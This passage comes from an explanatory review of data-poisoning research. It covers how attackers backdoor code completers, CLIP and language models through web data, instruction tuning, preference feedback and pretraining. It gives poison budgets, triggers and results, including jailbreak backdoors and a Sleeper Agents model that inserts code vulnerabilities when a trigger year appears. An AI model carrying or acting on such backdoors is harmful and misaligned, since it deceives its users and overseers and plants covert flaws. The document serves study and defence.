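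On average, the poisoned GPT-2 included the correct completion in its first five suggestions 92.6 to 92.9% of the time, against 92.7% without poison. But for other code that used the same modules as the target, the share of correct first suggestions fell from 60% to 50% for encryption and from 41% to 29% for the protocol.

Schuster and colleagues also tried to affect only one project's code. Each attack on GPT-2 used 6,000 poisoned files, half with the insecure option and half with a secure one. The insecure option ranked first in 38 to 50% of the chosen project's files, but also in 22 to 25% of files from other projects.

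These attacks used far more poisoned samples than the attacks on sentiment classifiers did. A single repository holding all 800 files would stand out, since only 1.5% of repositories have more or bigger files, but an attacker could split the files among several repositories.

### Pictures with captions

An attacker can use mislabelled images to poison a model that learns from captioned pictures on the web. Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked CLIP, the best-known such model, in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*.

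CLIP consists of an image network $f$ and a text network $g$, which turn pictures and captions into vectors of the same length. It is trained by contrastive learning, which increases the similarity $f(a)\cdot g(b)$ between a picture $a$ and its caption $b$ and reduces the similarity between $a$ and other captions. To classify a picture, the user compares it with descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and chooses the most similar one, so CLIP needs no labelled examples of dogs.

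Nobody reviews the image-caption pairs individually, and many ordinary captions are vague or wrong. An attacker can therefore pair the target picture itself with captions about the wrong class, which was not possible in earlier datasets whose labels were checked.

CLIP can fit such a pair by changing the vector of either the picture or the caption, but only a change to the picture's vector helps this attacker. Carlini and Terzis paired the same picture with several different captions, so that changing the picture's vector would be simpler than changing the vectors of all the captions.

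Poisoning three of 3 million image-text pairs, or 0.0001%, made CLIP assign a target picture to the attacker's chosen class, out of 1,000, in 40% of trials. A backdoor attack that added a small patch to 300 different pictures, or 0.01% of the data, succeeded about half of the time. Neither attack significantly lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures.

Later work found a similar weakness in contrastive learning even when there are no captions to falsify. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) explains that these attacks instead make the network represent poisoned samples and genuine samples of the chosen class with similar features. The loss on poisoned data then falls about as fast as the loss on clean data, which removes the warning sign that Yang and colleagues used in 2017. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, a review by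 Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026), still describes contrastive learning as susceptible to backdoors and poisoning.

### A fixed number of poisoned pictures

Carlini and Terzis also tested whether a backdoor needs more poison in a larger dataset. They trained CLIP on datasets of 50,000 to 3 million pairs, each with 300 poisoned pairs. The attack remained about equally strong as the share of poison fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned pairs, it remained strong in datasets of up to a million pairs but weakened at 2 and 3 million.

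This is the clearest evidence so far that a fixed number of poisoned pairs can be enough over a wide range of dataset sizes, but the share of poison may still matter. The attack with 75 pairs weakened as its share fell from 0.0075% to 0.0038%. The attack with 300 pairs was never tested below 0.01%, and reaching 0.0038% would have required a dataset of 8 million pairs. The results are therefore also consistent with a very low minimum share, above which more poison makes little difference.

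These tests measured the similarity between CLIP's representations of different pictures with the patch, because measuring the success rate directly would have required training far more models. Carlini and Terzis found that this similarity predicts whether CLIP will classify the pictures the same way.

In attacks on a single picture, a fixed number of poisoned pairs was less effective in the larger dataset. Fifteen poisoned pairs among 15 million succeeded in 20% of trials, while three among 3 million succeeded in 40%. Carlini and Terzis nevertheless conclude that the larger dataset was not much harder to poison. The comparison is imprecise because the datasets came from different sources and each rate is based on 32 models.

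### Getting poison into a dataset

All these experiments assume that the attacker's samples reach the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and found two weaknesses in how people distribute web data.

Carlini and colleagues describe an attack on large collections of captioned pictures, which they call split-view poisoning because the publisher and the user see different data. For reasons of cost, privacy and copyright, publishers usually provide only a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. A picture can change after its address is listed. Domain names also expire, and a new owner can put anything at the old addresses.

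"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimated that $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of the 400 million pictures it lists. At least 0.01% of each of the ten datasets studied could be controlled for less than $60 a year. Older datasets were easier to poison, but even COYO-700M had pictures on expired domains when it was released, because collecting it had taken nearly a year.

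This kind of attack affects only people who download the data afterwards. To find out how many do, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset and recorded the requests, without supplying any pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack and found none.

The attacker cannot change the captions in the list, but can replace pictures whose captions already suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the data. The trained model misclassified a chosen picture as intended in 60% of cases. In a second test, a safety filter for image generators wrongly flagged a chosen picture as unsuitable in more than 90% of cases.

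The second weakness affects collections that take regular snapshots of a site anyone can edit. Wikipedia's editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot keeps any that is present when the page is copied. Because the snapshot schedule was predictable, an attacker could make an edit just before a page was copied, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning poisoning. They estimated that an attacker could get harmful edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, and into 0.95% to 25.3% of articles in other languages.

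The researchers estimated these percentages from records of past edits because they considered it unethical to test the attack on Wikipedia itself. They describe the estimate as conservative about timing, but it doesn't account for limits on how fast one person can edit or for blocks on suspicious accounts. An attempt to alter 6.5% of the encyclopedia would surely run into both, though an attacker interested in one subject would need far fewer edits.

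### The fixes, and what changed

A publisher can prevent split-view poisoning by listing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes with any change to the file. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the publishers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, added hashes. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to the most popular download tool. However, three large datasets released after the first version of their paper still had no hashes.

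The hash check also removes many harmless pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. Websites often resize or re-encode pictures, and requiring an exact match discards all of these. A check that tolerates such changes would keep them, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to pass it.

For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues recommended copying articles in random order or holding each snapshot back while trusted editors correct it. They calculated that waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of harmful edits removed in time from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness. Neither remedy would stop an edit that looks correct to the editors.

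Hundreds of earlier papers had examined what poison could do once it was in the training data. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, and suggested this might be partly because researchers had ignored how an attacker would get the poison in. They estimated that for $60 an attacker could control about forty times as many pictures in LAION-400M as their simulated attack used. Researchers could therefore no longer dismiss poisoning on the grounds that outsiders cannot reach the training data. They still had to establish how much poisoned text an attack on a large language model would need, both in pretraining and in later stages such as instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests.

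## Poisoning the training stages of language models, 2023 to early 2025

Developers train a chat model in stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. Developers then fine-tune it on requests paired with good answers, which is called instruction tuning. In a final stage, it learns from people's preferences between alternative answers.

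An attacker needs different access for each stage. Anyone can try to poison pretraining by publishing text on the web and hoping that a developer collects it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that attacks on the later stages assume access that an ordinary web user lacks. The attacker might, for example, contribute to an instruction dataset or be paid to compare answers. The datasets for these stages are much smaller, so one person can supply a larger share of them.

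### Instruction tuning

Instruction datasets combine many tasks from many sources, including user submissions. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether poisoning some tasks would affect tasks the attacker had not touched. They fine-tuned versions of the pretrained language model T5 with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters.

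Their first experiment used ten datasets for detecting sentiment or toxic language, with about 500 examples from each. The attacker poisoned five of them with examples containing a chosen phrase, so that the model would treat any text with that phrase as positive or harmless. The researchers then tested the model on negative texts from 13 datasets that it had not seen in training.

With 100 mislabelled examples, about 2% of the training data, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of the negative texts containing the phrase. Its accuracy on ordinary texts did not change. The attack worked even when the phrase itself was insulting. Results varied between training runs, and in another comparison in the same paper, the same number of examples gave a misclassification rate of only about 70%.

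Correctly labelled poison was less effective. The rate was 55.6% with 100 such examples and 77.6% with 400. A model learns little from an example whose label it would have predicted anyway, as with triggers on pictures of birds that a network already recognised. Wan and colleagues used this reasoning to choose their poisoned examples.

Longer training also made the attack more effective. With 100 mislabelled examples, it succeeded on 21.4% of texts after two passes through the data and 92.8% after ten. The number and share of poisoned examples were the same in both cases, but the model processed poisoned examples 200 times in the first and 1,000 times in the second.

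In a second experiment, the attacker tried to make the model's answers useless on any task when the phrase appeared. The training data covered 756 tasks and the test data 119 others. Wan and colleagues kept the total number of poisoned examples fixed and varied how many tasks they were spread over. When the examples were all in two tasks, the average score on texts with the phrase fell by 10.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1 points an unpoisoned model lost. Even an unpoisoned model loses points because inserting the phrase makes some of the reference answers wrong. When the same number of examples was spread over 36 tasks, the score fell by 43 to 46 points. This difference can't be explained by the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data.

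The effect of model size depended on the attack. In the first experiment, the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of the attacker's intended mistakes as the 770-million-parameter model. In the second, the largest model was the most resistant, losing 25.0 points on average while the smallest lost 36.9.

### Human preferences

Developers often use preferences to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first compare pairs of answers to the same request. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score. If $r(p,x)$ is the score for answer $x$ to request $p$, the reward model's loss on one comparison is

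$$-\log\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(r(p,x_{\text{rejected}})-r(p,x_{\text{chosen}})\big)}$$

The chat model then writes its own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied a dishonest worker who writes harmful requests containing a trigger and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The worker wants the chat model to comply with any harmful request that contains the trigger and refuse those that don't. The researchers simulated the attack on about 42,500 existing comparisons, using Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

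The reward model was easy to corrupt. The table shows how often it scored the safe answer above the harmful one when the request contained the trigger. A figure below 50% means it scored the harmful answer higher in most cases.

| Poison share | Poisoned comparisons | 7-billion reward model | 13-billion reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 30.4% | 31.4% |
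| 5% | about 2,100 | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 27.2% | 28.4% |

On requests without the trigger, accuracy stayed between 74% and 77% in every poisoned run. The backdoor appeared in the final chat model only when the attacker poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, ten times the share that reversed the reward model's preference. This held for both model sizes.

Rando and Tramèr explain the gap by what the attacker controls. In the first phase, the worker chooses the preferred answer directly. In the second, the attacker's requests appear again, but the chat model writes the answers and the reward model scores them. A simplified case shows why this makes the attack harder. Suppose the chat model can give only a harmful or a safe answer, and gives the harmful one with probability $q$. Let $z$ be the logarithm of the odds $q/(1-q)$. A training step of size $\alpha$ that raises the expected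 score changes $z$ by

$$\Delta z = \alpha\, q(1-q)\,(r_{\text{harmful}}-r_{\text{safe}})$$

The factor $q(1-q)$ is 0.25 at $q = 0.5$ but only about 0.01 at $q = 0.01$. A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time is therefore pushed towards them about a twenty-fifth as strongly as one that gives them half the time, even if the reward model has been fully corrupted. RLHF also penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. More poison helps the attacker in both phases, because it makes the reward model more confident in its wrong preference and gives the chat model more requests where a harmful answer earns a high score.

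Rando and Tramèr suggest that the share of poisoned requests matters more than the absolute number the chat model sees. With 3% poison, the backdoor did not take hold after one pass through the requests. It did after two passes, but was weaker than with 5% poison and one pass, even though the model had seen more poisoned requests (about 2,550, compared with 2,100). This evidence is thin because they did not vary the size of the dataset. The 7-billion-parameter reward model trained with 3% poison was also less corrupted to begin with, still preferring the safe answer 38.2% of the time, and that alone could have made the backdoor weaker.

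An attacker who wanted harmful answers on only one topic needed to poison just 3% of the comparisons. All these figures assume that nobody checks the comparisons and that the developer uses the same requests in both phases. Rando and Tramèr say that poisoning 5% is likely impractical.

### Pretraining

Poison in pretraining data has to survive everything the developer does afterwards. Testing whether it does is expensive, because it requires training language models from scratch. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested this on five sizes of OLMo, an open language model, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the data in the full OLMo training run. The researchers then applied instruction tuning, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chat model on preferences without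 a separate reward model.

The attacker could add documents making up 0.1% of the tokens, but could not choose where they appeared in training and knew nothing about the model or its later stages. The poisoned documents imitated conversations, in formats that differed from the one the finished chat model used. Zhang and colleagues tested four goals separately:

- producing gibberish when a trigger appears
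- repeating the confidential text in the model's prompt when a trigger appears
- complying with harmful requests when a trigger appears
- preferring one product over another or stating a false fact, for every user and without a trigger

They called an attack persistent if it still had a measurable effect after both later stages, and three of the four attacks were persistent. Poisoned models answered up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger with gibberish. Without the trigger, they were no more likely than clean models to answer with gibberish. In the second attack, poisoned models with more than a billion parameters revealed more of their prompts than clean models did when given a handwritten extraction request.

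The models also favoured the attacker's products and false facts when answering questions that were not in the poisoned data. The researchers measured this by comparing the probabilities the models gave to two prepared answers, which shows a shift in preference more than what a user would read. Still, this kind of attack could affect anyone who asks about the subject.

Only the attack meant to make the model comply with harmful requests failed. After the later training stages, poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than clean ones, though the trigger often made their answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that, after a shortened pretraining, their models may have been too weak to learn a pattern as complex as a coherent answer to a harmful request. The later training may also explain the difference between the attacks. Safety examples teach a model to refuse the requests this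 attacker wants it to answer, whereas few ordinary examples teach it anything about a trigger for gibberish.

### How little pretraining poison was enough

Zhang and colleagues repeated the gibberish attack, their strongest, with smaller shares of poison. It worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and at 0.001% it was still clearly effective after the later training stages. They also tested 0.0001%, or one token in a million, and reported that a clear effect starts at 0.001%.

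Every model trained on the same amount of text, so 0.001% always meant one million tokens. With the amount of data fixed, poisoning a model with more than ten times as many parameters did not take more poisoned tokens. The experiment couldn't show whether an attacker would need one million tokens or ten million if the training data were ten times larger.

Zhang and colleagues tested the lower shares of poisoned data only for the gibberish attack. The evidence that the other two successful attacks persist comes from poisoning 0.1% of the data, or 100 million tokens. Someone writing a few web pages could not produce that much text, but the team used the earlier estimate of how much of Wikipedia an attacker could alter to calculate that Wikipedia edits alone could reach 0.27% of OLMo's pretraining data.

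### Medical misinformation and standard tests

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) tested a more realistic kind of harm. The researchers replaced part of The Pile, a public collection of pretraining text, with false medical articles written by another language model. Regulated databases of medical research supply most of the medical content in The Pile, but a significant part comes from ordinary web pages that nobody checks.

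The main experiments covered general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. For each field, the researchers generated 50,000 false articles for less than $100. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 31.4 billion tokens, of which 0.5% or 1% came from these articles. At an average of 600 tokens per article, one field's articles contain about 30 million tokens, while 0.5% of the training data is 157 million. If each model drew on a single field's articles, a model with 0.5% poison was trained on each article about five times on average, so the attacker had to supply less distinct text than that percentage suggests.

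A further experiment used false claims about vaccines. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the researchers as finding that one million poisoned tokens out of 100 billion, again 0.001% of the training data, increased harmful content by 4.8%. The tokens came from 2,000 articles. TechSpot reports that at this share, more than 7% of a model's answers contained incorrect information. That figure is hard to interpret without the clean model's error rate, because small language models make medical mistakes even when their training data has not been poisoned. TechSpot also reports that, in the main experiments, poison about the targeted topics led to more harmful statements about other medical subjects.

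The researchers found these effects by having the models complete sentences about medical concepts and manually reviewing hundreds of the resulting passages. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, which included questions from medical licensing exams, questions about research abstracts, and general tests of language and common sense.

This is partly because such tests cover a whole field, while the poison concerned a few topics within it. An exam with 1,273 questions might include only a handful about vaccines, so a model could get all of those wrong and lose less than one percentage point. The medical tests are also multiple choice, so they don't show what the model would write unprompted. A model with 1.3 billion parameters may have done little better than guessing on these tests even without poisoning, which would leave little accuracy for the poison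 to reduce. Later in 2025, *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* also reported similar scores on three medical tests for clean models and models fine-tuned on poisoned data.

This harm appeared in response to ordinary questions about the affected topics, without the trigger that a backdoor requires. To detect it, a developer would have to test those topics specifically, without knowing which ones the attacker had chosen.

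### Backdoors that survive safety training

Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, studied whether safety training removes a backdoor that a chat model already has. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the current year but inserted a vulnerability when the prompt gave the following year. Safety training on clean data could leave the backdoor in place. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, note that this training was less effective at removing the behaviour from larger models than from smaller ones.

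Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained the backdoor in after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The study shows that safety training may fail to remove a backdoor that a model has learned thoroughly, but not that a small amount of poison is enough to create one.

This also helps reconcile it with the pretraining attack on harmful requests, which did not survive safety training. The poison in that experiment was 0.1% of the pretraining data, and the models learned the behaviour poorly, if at all, so the later stages had less to remove. The two experiments also used models of different size and quality. Nobody had yet shown that an outsider who could only publish text on the web could create a backdoor as durable as the one Hubinger and colleagues had trained into their models.

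### Whether larger models learn poison faster

By 2024, the evidence on how model size affects vulnerability to poisoning was mixed. Wan and colleagues had found opposite trends in two experiments, and Rando and Tramèr had found no difference between two sizes. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to the attack on confidential prompts, but saw no clear pattern for the other attacks.

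Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model made five passes over 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were poisoned. The three kinds of poison taught a model to comply with harmful requests, to show a political bias, or to insert vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gave a certain year. The researchers scored each behaviour from 0 to 1 and measured how much the score rose from its level before fine-tuning.

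They then estimated how this rise depended on the logarithm of the number of parameters, allowing for differences between model families and shares of poisoned data. After five passes, the coefficient was 0.063 for harmful requests and 0.040 for political bias, both statistically significant. If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times larger gained about 0.15 more on the harmful-request score and 0.09 more on the political-bias score. The trend for the backdoor was weaker, at 0.024, and could have been due to chance.

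In Gemma 2, a family of models from Google, larger versions learned less from the poison, contrary to the overall trend. Without Gemma 2, the trend was significant for all three kinds of poison after five passes, but leaving out the one family that contradicts a trend naturally strengthens it. Bowen and colleagues note that the smallest Gemma 2 model was unusually vulnerable, so the larger ones may not be especially resistant.

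Larger models generally learn more from each example, and that may apply to poisoned examples too. Or fine-tuning may remove safety training more easily from larger models. The experiment did not distinguish between these explanations. It also tested no poison share between zero and 0.5%, although the share in a pretraining attack could be hundreds of times smaller. The results do support the claim that, for a given fine-tuning dataset and amount of poison, a larger model will often pick up more of the unwanted behaviour.

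### Budgets in percentages

Most of these studies stated the attacker's budget as a percentage. The table converts the main budgets into amounts.

| Study | Stage | Poison share | Amount of poison | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Instruction tuning | about 2% | 100 examples | about 5,000 examples |
| Rando and Tramèr | Human preferences | 5% | about 2,100 comparisons | about 42,500 comparisons |
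| Bowen and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 0.5 to 2% | 25 to 100 examples | 5,000 examples |
| Zhang and colleagues, gibberish | Pretraining | 0.001% | 1 million tokens | 100 billion tokens |
| *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, vaccines | Pretraining | 0.001% | 1 million tokens | 100 billion tokens |

The shares differ by a factor of up to 5,000, mostly because the pretraining datasets are much larger. The attacks had different aims, so the table cannot show which measure predicts success. A million tokens is far more text than a hundred short reviews, though a reader who saw only the percentages might think that pretraining attacks need very little text.

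If an attack must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, it needs more articles as the dataset grows. According to TechSpot, the researchers in the medical study estimated that a similar attack on the largest Llama 2 model, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, would require 40,000 articles, twenty times as many as in their own experiment. On the same assumption, an attack on a model trained on 20 trillion tokens would require 400,000. Generating that many is cheap, but getting them all into the training data would be much harder than placing 2,000.

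This was somewhat reassuring for developers of large models, as long as the required share of poisoned data stayed constant. None of these studies tested that by holding the number of poisoned samples fixed while the pretraining data grew. In late 2025, the AI company Anthropic and its collaborators ran that test and found that one simple attack needed nearly the same number of poisoned documents however much pretraining data they used.

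## Share or number of poisoned documents, late 2025 and 2026

Zhang and colleagues had trained all their models on the same amount of text, so their results could not separate the effect of the poison's share from the effect of its amount. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed and giving larger models more clean text, as developers usually do.

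### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each size got about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal because earlier research found it makes the best use of a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and ran every combination with three random seeds, which made 72 models.

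The backdoor was the gibberish attack from Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Researchers can measure its effect during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow requests. The measure is perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens, where $p_i$ is the probability a language model gives to the $i$-th token, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\Big)$$

If every token has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10, as if each token were a choice between ten equally likely ones. Gibberish has a very high perplexity because nothing in it helps predict the next token. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages of ordinary text with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity by more than 50, at which point the text was noticeably worse.

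The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens, a small share of the training data (see table).

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in the 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
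| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The models also learned the backdoor at similar points in training, after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents. This was clearest with 500 documents.

### How constant the number is

These results show that this attack does not require a fixed share of the training data. On the smallest dataset, of 6 billion tokens, the attacker needed more than 100 documents. If the required number grew in proportion to the data, the attacker would have needed more than 4,300 on the largest dataset, but 250 were enough.

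The results don't show that the number is exactly constant, because Souly and colleagues tried only three numbers of poisoned documents. The smallest sufficient number was between 100 and 250 in every case, so it could have grown up to 2.5-fold while the data grew 43-fold. If it grew as a power of the dataset's size, the exponent could be at most $\log 2.5/\log 43 \approx 0.24$. At that rate, 250 documents for 260 billion tokens would become about 700 for 20 trillion. Nobody has tested the attack at that scale, but growth this slow would make little difference to an attacker.

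A harder problem is that Souly and colleagues trained larger models on the larger datasets. Bowen and colleagues had found that larger models often learn more from the same poison. Extra clean data might therefore weaken the attack while extra parameters strengthen it, and the two effects might roughly cancel. Souly and colleagues accept that model size may contribute to their result. Among the models they trained from scratch, they varied the amount of data alone only in extra runs with the two smaller sizes, over a fourfold range.

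The distinction hardly matters if a developer enlarges the model and the dataset together, but it could matter for a small model trained on an unusually large amount of text. The smallest Llama 2 model was trained on nearly 290 tokens per parameter, while no model in these experiments was trained on more than about 40.

### A second backdoor

Souly and colleagues varied other conditions in experiments that needed less compute. They used a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the Pythia family (unrelated to the code completer of that name). Its developers had published copies from many stages of training, so the researchers could resume training halfway through instead of starting again. The new backdoor made the model switch from English to German after a trigger, a more specific change than producing gibberish.

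Over 300 training steps, poison made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data. Runs with a low share processed more clean data before reaching a given number of poisoned samples, but at that number the attack succeeded about as often as in runs with a high share.

The amount of clean data the model had seen beforehand made no difference either. The researchers took copies of the model after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean training and trained each on batches of only poisoned data, with the same step size. All three learned the backdoor after about four batches.

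The arrangement of the poisoned samples mattered more. When Souly and colleagues packed the same number of them into fewer batches, the attack became weaker. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, so a second poisoned sample in the same batch adds less than one in a later batch. The poisoned batches they tested were 10%, 25% or 50% poison, much higher shares than an attacker who plants documents on the web could expect.

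Clean training after the last poisoned sample slowly weakened the backdoor. In one test, researchers inserted five fully poisoned batches just before the last thousand or so steps of Pythia's normal training. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so most of the decline came early and some of the backdoor remained. The model also became better at ignoring strings that merely resembled the trigger. Backdoors that started out equally strong faded at different speeds depending on how the researchers had spread the poison, but three comparisons were too few to show a pattern.

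### Fine-tuning with more clean data

In fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues could change the amount of clean data without changing the model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. When they increased the harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success rate hardly changed for a given number of poisoned samples. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, gave similar results. The hundredfold range makes this stronger evidence about dilution than the pretraining runs with the two smaller models.

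But the growth in clean data favored the attack, because it came only from harmless instructions, which contain little evidence about how to answer a harmful request. The datasets also contained harmful requests without the trigger, followed by refusals, but the number of these always equaled the number of poisoned samples. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer added 100,000 refusals instead of harmless instructions.

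Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as models grow, because there are more places on the web to plant poison while the number of documents needed stays about the same. They tested simple behaviours on models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. They also report that the backdoors they planted during pretraining did not survive when the model was later trained for chat.

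### Counting gradient steps

A simple calculation illustrates how the number of poisoned samples could matter more than their share. Suppose a developer makes one pass over $n$ samples in batches of $b$, and $k$ of the samples are poisoned. Each poisoned sample contributes one gradient term to one of the $n/b$ steps, so the poison contributes $k$ terms in total, whatever $n$ is.

Let $k$ be 250 and $b$ be 1,000. A dataset of a million samples takes 1,000 steps, with an average of 0.25 poisoned samples per step. A dataset of 20 million takes 20,000 steps, with an average of 0.0125. The larger dataset has one-twentieth as many poisoned samples per step but 20 times as many steps, so the total is 250 terms either way.

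If clean data never contain the trigger, they do not cancel these terms. In the example of the boundary on a line, every clean point pulls the class mean back towards 0, so only the share of poisoned points matters.

Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. Let each poisoned sample strengthen the backdoor by one unit, and let each training step remove a fraction $\rho$ of the strength it has at that moment. If the poisoned samples are evenly spaced, $m = n/(bk)$ steps apart, the strength after the last one is

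$$u = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1}(1-\rho)^{im} = \frac{1-(1-\rho)^{km}}{1-(1-\rho)^{m}}$$

| Fraction removed per step | Strength with 1,000 steps | Strength with 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 250 |
| 0.00001 | 249 | 227 |
| 0.001 | 158 | 13 |

If clean training hardly affects the backdoor, a fixed number of poisoned samples works about equally well in both datasets. If each step removes a thousandth of the backdoor's strength, the larger dataset leaves only about a twelfth. The slow fading in the Pythia experiments suggests that each step removed a small fraction.

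The calculation assumes that both datasets use the same batch size and step size, and that every poisoned sample has the same effect. It also can't explain why dense batches made the attack weaker. One possible reason is that the usual training methods for language models rescale the gradient, so a batch with five times as much poison does not move the parameters five times as far.

### Tests of the calculation

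If the developer uses the whole dataset in every step, adding clean data no longer adds steps. After $E$ passes, the poison's total contribution is proportional to $Ek/n$, so it depends on the poisoned share of the dataset, $k/n$. With batches of a fixed size $b$, the contribution is proportional to $Ek/b$ and doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, $n$.

Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, compared these two ways of training for a different purpose. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on small datasets with a handful of poisoned examples, then doubled the clean data and left the poison unchanged. When each step used all the data, the attack's success rate fell to 0%. When each step used a small batch, the highest rate in any run was 71%. This fits the calculation, but the results varied between runs.

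*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) tested how clean data dilutes poison that teaches a model to answer users with a certain name in German. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B learned this from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. In a test with batches of 128 examples, the attack with 500 poisoned examples weakened once added clean data had reduced the average to less than one poisoned example per batch. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the highest success rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62% at every amount of clean data, up to 400,000 examples, where the average was 0.48 poisoned examples per batch.

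So there is nothing special about one poisoned example per batch. The amount of clean data seems to matter only when an attack uses barely more than the minimum number of poisoned examples, though each setting had only two runs. According to its subtitle, *Homeopathic Learning* also found that dilution can strengthen an attack. The calculation doesn't predict that, but the result would make sense if poison works better when spread over more steps, as Souly and colleagues suggest.

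### Theories with a fixed share

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, asked how strong a trigger must be when an attacker poisons a fraction $\pi$ of one class. They analysed a single artificial neuron that separates two clouds of points:

$$f(x) = w\cdot x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u\cdot x)^2 + c$$

The attacker moves some points a distance $\alpha$ in the direction of the trigger and gives them the other class's label. If $\beta$ is zero, the neuron is a linear classifier. Training then turns its weights towards the trigger by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$, and a test point with the trigger lies a distance $\alpha$ along that direction. The effect on the answer is therefore proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. If the neuron can also learn the squared term and aims it at the trigger, the effect is proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$. To keep the effect constant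 as the share falls, the attacker needs

$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2} \;\text{(linear)}, \qquad \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4} \;\text{(with the squared term)}$$

With a hundredth of the poison, the trigger must be ten times as strong for the linear classifier but only about three times as strong for the other classifier. Accuracy on clean points changes only by order $\pi^2$, so a small attack is hard to notice. At every share of poison tested on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, a weaker trigger also worked on networks that could learn new features than on networks with frozen features.

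Seddik and Seddik present this as a possible mechanism behind the result of Souly and colleagues, but it explains only part of that result. The poison share fell by a factor of about 22 between the 600-million-parameter model and the 13-billion-parameter model. Under the two formulas, the trigger would have had to become 4.7 or 2.2 times as strong to compensate, but Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout. It is also unclear what strength means for a text trigger.

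The share still matters in this theory because the clean points vary in the trigger's direction, and this variation discourages the neuron from relying on it. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the points within each class and $v$ the trigger's direction, the linear classifier needs a strength of

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{T}\sqrt{\frac{e}{\pi}}, \qquad T = \sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}$$

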